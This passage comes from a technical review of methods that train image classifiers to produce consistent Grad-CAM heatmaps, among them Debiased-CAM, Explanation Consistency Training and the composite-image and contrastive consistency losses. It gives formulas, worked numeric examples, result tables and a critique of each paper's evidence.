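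The result was less expected in the colour-balance test, where fine-tuning on miscoloured pictures left prediction quality about the same and made the heatmaps less consistent than they were without fine-tuning.

### Testing the heatmaps on people

Zhang's group also tested the heatmaps on people, which is rare. Suh, Smith and colleagues searched 18,254 papers on explainable AI and found only 128 with any kind of human study (*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, 2025).

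In the first study, 32 online participants marked the grid cells they considered most important for the label in ten sharp photographs. They then saw each photograph at a random level of blur, with three heatmaps side by side: one from the sharp image, one from Debiased-CAM and one from the ordinary network given the blurred image. For blurred photographs, participants gave the sharp image's heatmap an average of 8.17 out of 10 for how well it represented the label. Debiased-CAM's heatmaps averaged between 6.07 and 7.32 depending on the blur, and the ordinary network's between 2.80 and 4.89. Comparing the heatmaps with the cells participants had marked produced the same ranking.

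The second study tested whether the heatmaps help. Each of 155 participants judged what seven pictures showed, given a predicted label and one heatmap for each. With weak blur, they made errors 18.2% of the time with the ordinary network's heatmap and 9.5% of the time with Debiased-CAM's. On a scale from −3 to 3, they rated the helpfulness of the ordinary heatmap at 0.15 and Debiased-CAM's at 1.56. With strong blur, Debiased-CAM did not improve their answers, but they still rated its heatmap as more helpful (0.60, compared with −0.49 for the ordinary one).

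The ratings are solid evidence that people preferred these heatmaps, but the evidence that people made fewer errors with them is weaker. The effect of heatmap type on correctness had a p-value of 0.043, in an analysis that tested many effects, while the p-values for its effect on the ratings were below 0.0001. The study also had no condition without a heatmap, so it doesn't show whether Debiased-CAM helped people or the ordinary network's heatmap misled them. One participant first thought a misleading heatmap made a blurry picture clearer, and noticed that it was "in the wrong spot" only after seeing the sharp version.

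The choice of pictures further limits the conclusions. Both studies used the same ten, one per class. The researchers chose pictures for which both networks classified the sharp version correctly, the sharp version's heatmaps represented the label well, and the ordinary network's heatmap became visibly wrong under strong blur. They always showed the heatmap for the correct class, even though the network may have misclassified the blurred picture. This design is a fair test of whether people notice a difference between good and bad heatmaps, but it doesn't test whether heatmaps help people catch a classifier's mistakes, which is one of the main reasons for having them.

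### Explanation Consistency Training

*Explanation Consistency Training* (Han, Tu and Li, 2021) addresses semi-supervised learning, in which a developer has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. A common approach is to perturb an unlabelled image and penalise the network if its output changes. Explanation Consistency Training (ECT) instead penalises the network if its explanation changes.

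For images, the explanation is a saliency map, the gradient of the top class's score $h^c$ with respect to every input pixel. This is an older and finer-grained attribution than Grad-CAM. The perturbation $A$ uses the same gradient. It shifts each pixel in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

$$A(x)=x-\varepsilon\,\nabla_x h^c(x),\qquad L_{heat}=\frac1U\sum_{u=1}^{U}\big\lVert\nabla_x h^c(x_u)-\nabla_x h^c(A(x_u))\big\rVert^2,$$

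where $U$ is the number of unlabelled images. The labelled images contribute an ordinary classification loss.

The argument for matching explanations is causal. Perturbing a picture of a cat should not change its label, because whatever makes it a picture of a cat is still there. Equal outputs are only a rough sign that the network has learned these causes, because it could output "cat" for different reasons each time. Learning the causes directly is impractical for large networks, so Han and colleagues use the explanation as a proxy. However, a saliency map shows what the network responds to, which need not be what makes the picture a cat, so a network that responds to the sofa in both versions would still satisfy the loss.

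They also argue that consistent explanations generally imply consistent outputs, since many explanations approximate the network by a linear function. But a linear function is a counterexample. For a one-pixel image, the score $h(x)=3x$ has a gradient of 3 everywhere, so the explanation never changes. But with $\varepsilon=1/3$ the perturbation moves $x=1$ to $x=0$, and the score falls from 3 to 0. In their experiments the outputs did become more consistent when they trained on explanations alone, so the implication may often hold in practice, but their derivation doesn't establish it.

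On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing, ECT reached 72.37% accuracy with 100 labels. A network trained on only the labelled images reached 68.90%, and Virtual Adversarial Training (VAT), the established method that matches outputs, reached 71.89%. ECT's lead over VAT was about half a point, less than the 1.34-point standard deviation of ECT's results over five runs. On handwritten digits, ECT was slightly ahead of VAT with 100 labels and slightly behind with 1,000. Unlabelled images evidently helped, but matching explanations was not clearly better than matching outputs.

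Han and colleagues also measured how stable the explanations were by dividing the squared change in the saliency map by the squared change in the image. ECT did much better than VAT, although the test used the same kind of perturbation as the training. Smaller saliency values alone can also improve the score, a weakness it shares with Guo and colleagues' loss, and Han and colleagues note that ECT's gradients were much smaller than the other methods'.

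The task in the text experiment was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, using data that the researchers had skewed so that gender was a strong clue. The explanation was the network's attention, the weight it gives to each word, and the perturbation replaced the words with the most weight. A second test set replaced gendered words such as "he" and "she" with neutral ones. The hybrid method matched both outputs and attention.

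| Method | Accuracy with gendered words (%) | Accuracy without them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled texts only | 92.64 | 72.68 |
| VAT (matches outputs) | 74.94 | 74.31 |
| ECT (matches attention) | 94.00 | 77.76 |
| Hybrid | 89.38 | 79.94 |

ECT and the hybrid did best without the gendered words, so they had learned more from the rest of the text. But ECT lost 16 points when those words were removed, so it was still using them.

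VAT's result casts some doubt on attention as an explanation. In the run that Han and colleagues inspected, VAT was the method that most often gave gendered words more attention than the other three did in the same text. If attention showed what the network relied on, removing those words should have hurt VAT badly, but its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. Changes in individual answers may have cancelled out, but the figures suggest that a network can attend to a word without depending on it much.

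### Lee and Cho: Grad-CAM on CIFAR-10

Lee and Cho (2021), in *Semi-supervised Image Classification with Grad-CAM Consistency*, took up the idea in a class project at a South Korean university and replaced the saliency map with Grad-CAM. Their loss has three terms:

$$L=\alpha L_S+\beta L_P+\gamma L_G.$$

$L_S$ is the classification loss on labelled images. $L_P$ is a pseudo-label loss, which uses the network's prediction for an unlabelled image as the label for a cropped, rotated or recoloured copy. $L_G$ is the mean squared difference between the Grad-CAM heatmaps of the original image and its copy. The printed formula compares the heatmaps directly, but according to a figure caption, the original image's heatmap is first given the same augmentation as the copy.

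Grad-CAM can use any convolutional layer, so Lee and Cho tried applying it at the end of each of a ResNet50's four blocks. They had 5,000 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, and added 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 unlabelled ones. The baseline, trained only on augmented labelled images, had an accuracy of 89.61%, with a standard deviation of 0.84 points between runs. The last column of the table gives results without the heatmap term.

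| Unlabelled per labelled image | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Pseudo-labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.87 ± 0.88 | 89.46 ± 1.58 | 89.89 ± 0.41 | 89.63 ± 0.15 | 89.19 ± 1.16 |
| 1.0 | 89.33 ± 1.47 | 89.59 ± 1.24 | 90.41 ± 0.12 | 90.10 ± 0.03 | 89.64 ± 1.57 |
| 2.0 | 90.48 ± 0.88 | 89.98 ± 0.88 | 90.99 ± 0.88 | 90.43 ± 0.88 | 90.56 ± 1.44 |

The best result at equal numbers, 90.41%, is 0.80 points above the baseline, which is less than the baseline's own spread. The best result overall, 90.99%, is 1.38 points above it. But pseudo-labels without any heatmaps reached 90.56% on the same images, more than three of the four heatmap versions, so most of that gain came from elsewhere. The remaining 0.43 points depend on picking the best of four layers afterwards, on the same validation images. Averaged over all twelve combinations, Lee and Cho put the gain at 0.31 ± 0.59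 points. (The identical spread of 0.88 across the last row is probably a mistake in their table.)

They suggest that later layers suit classes that differ as a whole, like cats and dogs, and earlier layers suit classes that differ in details, like leopards and cheetahs, but they can't test this with CIFAR-10 alone. They also didn't score the explanations, so the only evidence about the heatmaps is a few pictures in which the two versions look more alike after training.

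### When the target is wrong

The methods differ in which heatmap they treat as correct. Debiased-CAM takes it from a separate, frozen network and uses the true label to decide which class to explain. ECT and Lee and Cho's method compute both heatmaps with the network being trained, so on an unlabelled image they can only explain the class that this network predicts. If the network mistakes a cat for a dog, the loss trains it to produce consistent heatmaps for "dog".

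Take again the classifier that recognises a fish by the hand holding it, and put the hand at the top right of the picture and the fish at the bottom left. The heatmap of the clean image is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

With this as a fixed target, a second network that also uses the hand has a squared penalty of 0, while one that uses the fish has a penalty of $2^2+2^2=8$. The heatmap term therefore penalizes the correction. If both heatmaps come from the same network, the penalty is 0 whether they both mark the hand or both mark the fish, so only the classification loss can correct the mistake.

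One advantage of a fixed target is that the network can't satisfy the loss by making both heatmaps blank or uniform. ECT's small gradients are a mild case of this problem, though Han and colleagues count them as a benefit because they make the network less sensitive to perturbations. Pillai and colleagues later found that matching the heatmaps of an image and its augmented copy, without contrasting them with other images, spread the heat across the whole picture. Even with that contrast, unlabelled images improved the heatmaps little when labels were scarce. With labels for 1% of ImageNet, CGC raised Content Heatmap only from 46.08% to 46.76%.

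Zhang and colleagues call training towards untruthful heatmaps "futile" and recommend that people check the clean images' heatmaps first, which takes less work than drawing outlines. They also warn that a developer could use the same technique to make an unfair model look fair, for example by training its heatmaps to avoid faces while the model continues to discriminate.

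## 2021: the composite-image loss for consistent Grad-CAM

Pillai and Pirsiavash also compared two heatmaps from the network they were training, but for their Grad-CAM consistency loss (GC) they changed the image's surroundings, not the image itself.

A heatmap can highlight the wrong region because the explanation method doesn't accurately show what the classifier used, or because the classifier did use that region. Pillai and Pirsiavash took Grad-CAM as given and wanted the classifier to stop relying on context, such as the hand in the fish photographs.

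The composite-image loss is based on an idea from self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from unlabelled images through tasks with known answers, such as predicting how far a picture has been rotated. Nobody knows the correct heatmap for a photograph of a keyboard, but adding pictures without keyboards around the photograph should not change it.

### One training step

Suppose the training image $x$ shows a keyboard. The training code randomly picks three distractors, which are images with other labels, and puts all four images in random cells of a two-by-two grid. The images keep their original size, so four images of 224 by 224 pixels make a composite $c$ of 448 by 448. A ResNet can process the larger image because its final pooling layer averages over all positions in the feature map, however many there are.

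The network processes the keyboard image and the composite separately. For each, the code computes the Grad-CAM heatmap for "keyboard" and divides it by its sum, so that the values add up to 1. In a ResNet the plain image's heatmap $g_x$ has 7 by 7 cells and the composite's heatmap $g_c$ has 14 by 14, so $g_x$ fits exactly into one quadrant of $g_c$. The target $\tilde g_c$ consists of $g_x$ in the keyboard's quadrant and zeros in the other three. The full loss is

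$$L = L_{CE}(x,y) + \lambda\,\lVert g_c-\tilde g_c\rVert_1,$$

where $y$ is the label "keyboard". The cross-entropy applies only to the plain image, so the network never learns to label composites. Lambda is 25 on ImageNet and 1 on MS-COCO.

For a small example, let the plain image's heatmap have values of 0.8 and 0.2 in its top row and zeros below, and put the keyboard in the top left quadrant. The target and a possible heatmap for the composite are

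$$\tilde g_c=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.2&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad g_c=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.2&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0.3&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top left cell is 0.3 too low and a cell in the bottom right picture is 0.3 too high, so the penalty is 0.6. No composite with 30% of its heat on distractors can have a lower one. The misplaced heat counts once where it should not be, and since both heatmaps add up to 1, the same amount must be missing from the keyboard's quadrant. In general, if a share $d$ of the heat lies on distractors,

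$$\lVert g_c-\tilde g_c\rVert_1 \ge 2d.$$

Any penalty above this minimum comes from heat that has moved within the correct quadrant. If the top row of the composite's heatmap were 0.2 and 0.5 instead of 0.5 and 0.2, the penalty would be 1.2.

Even a network that ignored the distractors would not reach a loss of exactly zero, because convolutions near the edge of the keyboard picture take in pixels from the neighbouring picture in the composite, but blank padding in the plain image.

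The published formula leaves open two implementation details that affect how strong this penalty is. One is whether the norm sums or averages over cells. Taken literally, the formula sums, so the penalty can be as high as 2 and a lambda of 25 adds up to 50 to the loss. By comparison, a network that guesses evenly among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a cross-entropy of only 6.9. But PyTorch's built-in L1 loss averages over cells by default. With 196 cells, a lambda of 25 on the average equals a lambda of about 0.13 on the sum, and the penalty could add at most 0.26.

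It also matters whether gradients flow through the target. If they do, training can lower the loss by changing the plain image's heatmap as well as the composite's. Otherwise, the target is fixed within each step but still changes between steps, because the network being trained also produces the target.

### Which context the distractors can remove

In a ResNet with average pooling, the composite's logit for "keyboard" is the average of the class map over all four pictures. Heat on a distractor therefore marks regions in a picture of something else that add to the "keyboard" logit.

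Cross-entropy already discourages this to some extent. Each distractor also appears in training as an image in its own right, and cross-entropy then lowers its "keyboard" logit relative to that of the correct class. But the logit is only an average. Take a distractor whose class map for "keyboard" is

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&-1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}.$$

It contributes nothing to the logit because the positive cell cancels the negative cells. Grad-CAM sets the negative cells to zero and leaves the 3, so GC penalises it.

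The same reasoning shows when GC can correct the fish classifier. Both heatmaps come from the same network, so highlighting the hand in both does not increase the loss. The loss penalizes highlighting the hand only when a distractor also contains one and the "fish" heatmap highlights it there. People hold things in photographs of many other classes, so this should happen fairly often.

This correction does not apply to a clue that occurs with only one class. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) mentions models that recognised horses by a copyright watermark. If only the horse pictures have the watermark, no distractor will contain it, and a network that relies only on the watermark can have a GC penalty close to zero.

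The assumption that distractors lack the target class also sometimes fails on ImageNet, which gives each photograph one label even if it shows several things. A distractor labelled "desk" may also show a keyboard, so when the target class is "keyboard", the loss penalises correct evidence. This should be rare enough to do little harm, because the three distractors are drawn at random from about a thousand classes.

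### Element-wise Grad-CAM

Pillai and Pirsiavash considered Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients a mistake because it discards information about location. They followed a 2019 paper by Saha and colleagues and multiplied each cell by its own gradient:

$$g^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\,A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The two versions can disagree about whether a region counts for or against the class. Take a network with one feature map, whose gradient is 0.5 at the top left, −0.3 at the bottom right and zero elsewhere:

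$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \frac{\partial y}{\partial A}=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&-0.3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The average gradient is 0.05, so ordinary Grad-CAM gives 0.2 at the top left and 0.1 at the bottom right. This puts a third of the heat on the bottom-right cell, which lowers the score. The element-wise products at these two cells are 2 and −0.6, and the ReLU removes the negative one.

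Draelos and Carin published the same formula, without the ReLU, as HiResCAM. They proved that if a network ends in a single fully connected layer, the map for the last convolutional layer shows exactly what each location adds to the class score, apart from a constant. Ordinary Grad-CAM has no such guarantee and can highlight places the network did not use. The change of formula makes no difference for a standard ResNet, because average pooling makes the gradient equal in every cell.

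The choice of Grad-CAM formula does matter for AlexNet, which the proof doesn't cover because the network ends in three fully connected layers. GC raised AlexNet's Content Heatmap score (CH) from 45.78% to 48.10% with ordinary Grad-CAM, and from 46.79% to 55.20% with the element-wise version. Pillai and Pirsiavash take the higher element-wise scores as support for their view that averaging loses location information. But they appear to have used the element-wise formula in the training loss, so the size of the gain may also reflect the network adapting to that formula.

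### Why max pooling narrows the heatmap

Pillai and Pirsiavash made the same argument about the average pooling at the end of a ResNet. They tried replacing it with global max pooling (GMP), which keeps only the largest value of each feature map. The logit becomes

$$y^c=\sum_k w^c_k\,\max_{i,j}A^k_{ij},$$

and the gradient for each channel is $w^c_k$ at the cell with the largest value and zero everywhere else. In an element-wise heatmap, each channel can therefore contribute heat to one cell only.

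This narrows the heatmap even if the network has learned nothing new. Take a single feature map with an output weight of 1,

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}4&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and an object in the top left cell. With average pooling, 40% of the heat lies on the object. With max pooling the figure is 100%, although the feature map is the same. Ordinary Grad-CAM would hide the difference, because averaging the gradient over the cells gives $w^c_k/Z$ under either kind of pooling.

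*Object-Extent Pooling for Weakly Supervised Single-Shot Localization* (2017) explains that max pooling also affects training, because the network learns only from the place with the strongest response, which tends to be the most distinctive part of the object. Average pooling spreads the training signal evenly, so heatmaps tend to cover the whole object and some of its usual background.

On composites, max pooling can put more of the heat on distractors than average pooling does. Suppose a channel that supports "keyboard" has a value of 4 in three cells of the keyboard picture and 5 in one cell of a distractor. Average pooling puts 12 of the 17 units of heat on the keyboard picture, while max pooling puts all of the heat on the distractor.

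### Two new metrics

Pillai and Pirsiavash introduced Content Heatmap and two other metrics to supplement the Pointing Game (PG).

The Stochastic Pointing Game (SPG) treats the normalised heatmap as a probability distribution and samples 100 points from it. It reports the percentage that land on the object, with the same 15-pixel tolerance as the paper's Pointing Game. Without the tolerance and with infinitely many points, it would equal Content Heatmap.

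The Negative Quadrants Heatmap (NQH) score is the percentage of the true class's heat that lies on the three distractors, measured on composites made the same way as those in training. Lower scores are better. A uniform heatmap scores 75%, because the distractors fill three quarters of the composite.

Other researchers have used nearly the same test. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) scores explanation methods with the grid pointing game, which arranges images from different classes in a grid and measures the share of positive attribution in the correct cell. It uses only images that the network classifies confidently. *How to Probe* (2025) uses this game to compare differently trained networks, as Pillai and Pirsiavash do with NQH.

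*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* also notes that heat in the wrong cell may be faithful. In one of its grids, two dogs of different breeds sit in opposite corners, and the features of one affect the logit for the other. A heatmap method that left out this effect would score better even though it was less faithful.

The warning applies less strongly when the method stays the same and the network changes. In a ResNet with average pooling, heat on a distractor is evidence that goes into the logit, so if the distractor's share of the heat falls, the last layer takes a smaller part of its positive evidence from there. The distractor could still have some hidden influence, because each cell in the last layer receives information from a much larger area than its own patch, and near the borders that area includes the neighbouring picture.

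### Results on ImageNet

Pillai and Pirsiavash trained AlexNet and two sizes of ResNet. All figures are percentages, and the heatmaps for AlexNet are ordinary Grad-CAM.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | PG | SPG | CH | NQH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Ordinary | 56.51 | 72.8 | 53.45 | 45.78 | 43.53 |
| AlexNet | GC | 56.16 | 73.7 | 61.15 | 48.10 | 33.94 |
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 69.43 | 79.8 | 60.50 | 54.36 | 24.35 |
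| ResNet-18 | GC | 67.74 | 80.0 | 65.85 | 57.73 | 7.62 |
| ResNet-18 | Max pooling | 69.08 | 79.3 | 66.66 | 62.89 | 38.96 |
| ResNet-18 | Max pooling and GC | 69.02 | 79.6 | 68.74 | 65.35 | 31.15 |
| ResNet-50 | Ordinary | 76.13 | 80.0 | 60.95 | 54.78 | 21.48 |
| ResNet-50 | GC | 74.40 | 80.3 | 65.26 | 59.42 | 7.43 |
| ResNet-50 | Max pooling | 74.63 | 79.8 | 66.29 | 54.23 | 33.91 |
| ResNet-50 | Max pooling and GC | 74.14 | 79.6 | 69.51 | 59.70 | 21.30 |

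The most striking change is in NQH, which fell by about two thirds on both ResNets. It is also the least informative change, because NQH measures nearly the same thing as the training loss. The penalty is at least twice the share of heat on distractors, so an NQH of 21.48% means an average penalty of at least 0.43, and gradient descent could not have made the penalty small without lowering NQH. The drop shows that the training worked and that its effect carries over to new photographs, but it is little evidence that the heatmaps are better in any other respect.

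Content Heatmap is better evidence because the loss never uses the annotated boxes and the metric uses plain images without distractors. GC raised it by 4.64 points on ResNet-50 and 3.37 on ResNet-18, so penalising heat on other pictures also moved some heat away from the background of the picture itself. The Pointing Game scores hardly changed. The hottest point was already on the object in about 80% of images, and GC mostly reduced weaker heat elsewhere.

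Training with the composite-image loss lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 1.73 points, which is about 865 more mistakes on the 50,000 validation images. Pillai and Pirsiavash call the drop marginal, but it is large for users who never look at the heatmaps, because the training change does not benefit them.

Max pooling complicates the case for GC. On ResNet-18 it raised Content Heatmap by 8.53 points without any heatmap loss, two and a half times as much as GC, and lowered accuracy by only 0.35 points. But it also raised NQH from 24.35% to 38.96%, as one would expect if single strong responses in distractors capture whole channels. Adding GC brought NQH down only to 31.15%, so the network with the best Content Heatmap score on ResNet-18 still puts more "keyboard" heat on pictures without keyboards than the ordinary network does.

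On ResNet-50, max pooling slightly lowered Content Heatmap but raised SPG from 60.95% to 66.29%. Apart from sampling noise, the two metrics differ only in the 15-pixel tolerance, so about 12% of the max-pooled network's heat must lie just outside the box, versus about 6% for the ordinary network. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much one trusts the box edges.

Pillai and colleagues later used their own contrastive loss on unseen images to measure whether the GC networks' heatmaps follow flips, shifts and changes of scale. Lower is better, and GC reduced the loss only from 3.15 to 3.09 on ResNet-50 and from 3.19 to 3.14 on ResNet-18. This is not surprising, since the composite keeps every picture at its original size and orientation, so a network can learn to ignore the neighbouring pictures without learning to handle flips or changes of scale.

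### MS-COCO and other explanation methods

MS-COCO photographs can have several labels, so the training code picks one at random for the heatmaps and chooses distractors that lack it. With a ResNet-18, GC raised the F1 score averaged over classes from 59.81% to 61.50%, and the overall F1 from 67.56% to 68.59%. Pillai and Pirsiavash report this as an unintended benefit.

The loss may not have caused the gain. The GC network started from one already trained with GC on ImageNet, so it differs from the baseline in its starting point as well as in its loss. Max pooling alone gave nearly the same gain, with 61.19% and 68.41%. The paper also reports no repeated training runs. Its spreads for SPG, at most 0.02 points, are so small that they probably come from resampling the points with the same network.

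The heatmaps changed little by comparison. Under Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps the loss trains, Content Heatmap rose by only 0.80 points and NQH fell by only 0.92. The lower lambda may be one reason the changes were small.

Pillai and Pirsiavash also used MS-COCO to check whether the network had adapted only to Grad-CAM, by drawing heatmaps for the same networks with two methods that the loss had not used. The contrastive version of Excitation Backprop passes a signal back from the class through connections with positive weights, and is meant to highlight what distinguishes the class from others. FullGrad combines the output's sensitivity to the input with its sensitivity to individual neurons. Each table cell gives the score for the ordinary network and then for GC, both with average pooling.

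| Heatmap method | PG | SPG | CH | NQH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 61.5 → 63.8 | 43.25 → 44.26 | 29.15 → 29.95 | 29.27 → 28.35 |
| Excitation Backprop | 63.3 → 65.6 | 45.68 → 48.54 | 32.23 → 34.44 | 74.89 → 74.90 |
| FullGrad | 59.9 → 64.9 | 18.99 → 19.46 | 13.38 → 13.71 | 73.83 → 73.46 |

The localisation gains transfer to other explanation methods. They are larger with Excitation Backprop than with Grad-CAM, which would be hard to explain if the network had only learned to produce good-looking Grad-CAM heatmaps. The five-point Pointing Game gain with FullGrad is the largest in the table.

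The abstract makes the broader claim that the improvement carries over to other methods on all metrics. The NQH results contradict this. NQH did not change with Excitation Backprop, and its value of just under 75% is what a uniform heatmap would score. FullGrad does hardly better. Neither method's heatmaps identify which of the four pictures contains the object, with or without GC training. Both methods may be unsuited to composites, but then their NQH scores cannot show that the benefit transfers.

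The improvement also transferred less strongly on ImageNet. When Pillai and colleagues scored ResNet-50 with Excitation Backprop, GC raised Content Heatmap from 74.78% to 75.08%, far less than the 4.64-point gain with Grad-CAM.

### Adversarial attacks

Pillai and Pirsiavash expected max pooling to protect a network against adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image to make the classifier mislabel it. An attacker can add faint traces of "dog" all over a picture and average pooling will add them up, whereas max pooling requires a strong response in one place.

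They tested this with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which uses the gradient of the loss to shift every pixel by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss. The figures are for ResNet-50 on ImageNet and appear to be the percentages of images the network still classifies correctly.

| Training | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 | ε = 32 | ε = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
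| Ordinary | 3.11 | 2.98 | 2.95 | 2.89 | 2.30 | 1.06 |
| Max pooling | 6.27 | 6.20 | 6.23 | 5.99 | 4.81 | 1.95 |
| Max pooling and GC | 8.08 | 7.93 | 7.96 | 7.88 | 6.63 | 2.71 |

They conclude that max pooling with GC withstands much larger attacks than the baseline, and it does score higher at $\varepsilon=32$ than the ordinary network does at $\varepsilon=1$. But even the smallest attack cuts its accuracy from 74.14% to 8.08%, which is too low to count as robust in practice.

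FGSM also takes a single step along the gradient, and max pooling lets that gradient through at only a few cells. A better result in this table could therefore mean that the network resists the attack better, or only that it gives the attacker a less useful gradient. A stronger attack with many small steps could help tell which. There is no result for GC without max pooling, so the experiment shows only that GC adds about two points, for most attack sizes, to a network that already uses max pooling.

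### The missing comparisons

GC adds a heatmap penalty to training and also runs composites through the network. Pillai and colleagues later criticised the composites for being unlike natural images. Pillai and Pirsiavash did not train a network on composites without the heatmap penalty, for example by using an ordinary classification loss to teach it to name the four objects in each composite. Such training would also encourage the network to keep the evidence for each class separate from the other pictures, and it might give some of the same improvement without any second derivatives. The composites could also explain part of the lost accuracy, because ResNets rescale their internal values using running averages over the training images, and composites may distort those averages.

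They also did not test faithfulness. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) later did, in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, using insertion and deletion tests when they re-ran GC on vision transformers. The original evidence that GC stops a classifier from relying on context is a few example images. In one, the ordinary ResNet-18's heatmap for "harp" includes the player's hand, but the GC network's does not. A direct test would have been to cover the hand, or collect images of harps without players, and compare how much each network's accuracy dropped. Li and colleagues had run almost the same test with boats and water three years earlier.

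## 2021 to 2022: the contrastive Grad-CAM consistency loss

In October 2021, Pillai, Pirsiavash and three new co-authors proposed a second loss, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), and presented it at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2022. Like the method of Guo and colleagues, it compares the heatmap of an image with that of a flipped, cropped or rescaled copy. CGC adds a comparison with the heatmaps of other images.

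Pillai and colleagues saw several advantages in CGC over the composite-image loss, GC, which their paper abbreviates as GCC. CGC trains only on natural images, while GC's composites look nothing like the photographs a classifier is used on. GC also needs labels, both to decide which class to explain and to pick distractors from other classes. CGC explains the class to which the network assigns the highest probability, so its heatmap term also works on unlabelled photographs. It also requires each heatmap to be specific to its image, which is meant to rule out uniform heatmaps and central blobs.

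### Contrastive learning

The comparison with other images comes from contrastive learning, a way to train networks without labels. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, made two altered copies of every image in a batch by random cropping, recolouring and blurring. The two copies of an image are a positive pair, and all the other copies in the batch are its negatives. A network turned each copy into a vector, and the loss was low when the vectors of a positive pair were similar to each other and dissimilar to those of the negatives. In the largest batches, of 8,192 images, each pair had 16,382 negatives. A linear classifier trained on the best network's vectors reached 76.5% accuracy on ImageNet, matching a ResNet-50 trained on labels from the start.

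Without negatives, a network could give every image the same vector. Even with them, it can find shortcuts, because a contrastive loss rewards anything that makes the pairs easy to match, whether or not the researchers intended it. Chen and colleagues noticed that two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour alone and learn little about the content. Recolouring the crops removes this clue.

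Elsewhere in the explanation literature, "contrastive" means asking why the network chose one class and not another. Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020) ask "Why Spoonbill, rather than Flamingo?" in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* and get a heatmap of the bird's neck. Zhang, Gu and colleagues (2025) compute Grad-CAM from the difference between two class scores in *Finer-CAM*. These methods change the heatmap without retraining the network, whereas CGC keeps Grad-CAM and changes the training.

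### One training step

Pillai and colleagues use batches of 256 images. Each image $x_i$ in the batch takes one turn as the query, for which the training code does the following:

1. It runs the original image through the network, notes the most probable class, say "puma", and computes the Grad-CAM heatmap for that class, $g_i(x_i)$.
2. It picks a random transformation $T_i$, a combination of scaling, cropping and flipping, and applies it to the heatmap. The result is $T_i(g_i(x_i))$.
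3. It applies the same transformation to the image, runs the transformed image through the network and computes a second heatmap, $g_i(T_i(x_i))$. This heatmap is also for "puma", even if the network now prefers another class. The heatmaps from steps 2 and 3 are the positive pair.
4. It takes the heatmaps of the other 255 transformed images, $g_j(T_j(x_j))$, as negatives. Each has its own random transformation and its own most probable class.
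5. It computes the cosine similarity between the heatmap from step 2 and each of the 256 heatmaps from steps 3 and 4.

The loss for this image is

$$L_i=-\log\frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\,g_i(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(g_i(x_i)),\,g_j(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)},\qquad \mathrm{sim}(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Here $n$ is the batch size, and the sum in the denominator includes the positive pair. The fraction is a softmax, so the formula is the cross-entropy for the task of matching a transformed heatmap to the one that belongs to the same image. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly a difference in similarity affects the result. At $\tau=0.5$, a heatmap with the same pattern as the transformed one (similarity 1) gets $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the weight of one that shares no heat with it (similarity 0).

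The full training loss is

$$L=L_{CE}+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{n}L_i,$$

with a lambda of 0.5 for ResNet-50 and 1 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The ResNet-50 training command that Pillai and colleagues published with their code has the same batch size, temperature and lambda. Only the cross-entropy uses the labels.

The scaling is somewhat ambiguous, as it is in GC's published formula. The heatmap losses are summed over the batch, so the effective weight of the heatmap term depends on whether the cross-entropy is summed or averaged. If the code sums both or averages both, identical heatmaps contribute $0.5\times\ln 256$, or 2.8 per image, and the best possible ones contribute 1.8. Guessing on ImageNet gives a cross-entropy of 6.9, so the heatmap term would be noticeable but not dominant.

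To see the arithmetic on a small scale, take a batch of three images and let the transformation of the query be a left-to-right flip. The query's flipped heatmap, the heatmap of the flipped image and the two negatives are, in that order,

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

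The similarities of the last three to the first are 0.89, 0.71 and 0. Dividing them by 0.5 and exponentiating gives 5.98, 4.11 and 1. The positive pair accounts for 54% of the total, so the loss is 0.62. If the heat had stayed at the top left when the image flipped, the positive pair's similarity would have been 0 and the loss 1.81.

Crops can produce odd targets. Suppose 95% of the heat for "dog" lies on a dog and 5% on the sofa behind it, and the crop shows only the sofa. The cropped heatmap contains only that 5%, but cosine similarity ignores overall scale, so it counts as much as a complete heatmap. The loss then rewards the network for finding the same faint evidence of a dog in a picture of a sofa. Akter and colleagues allowed brain-scan crops as small as 8% of the image, and they caution that some may have excluded the relevant anatomy.

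### What a loss of 2.64 means

Pillai and colleagues also report the CGC loss on ImageNet's validation images to check that the effect of training carries over to new photographs. They computed it in batches of 32, so each query had 31 negatives. The values are hard to interpret without knowing their possible range.

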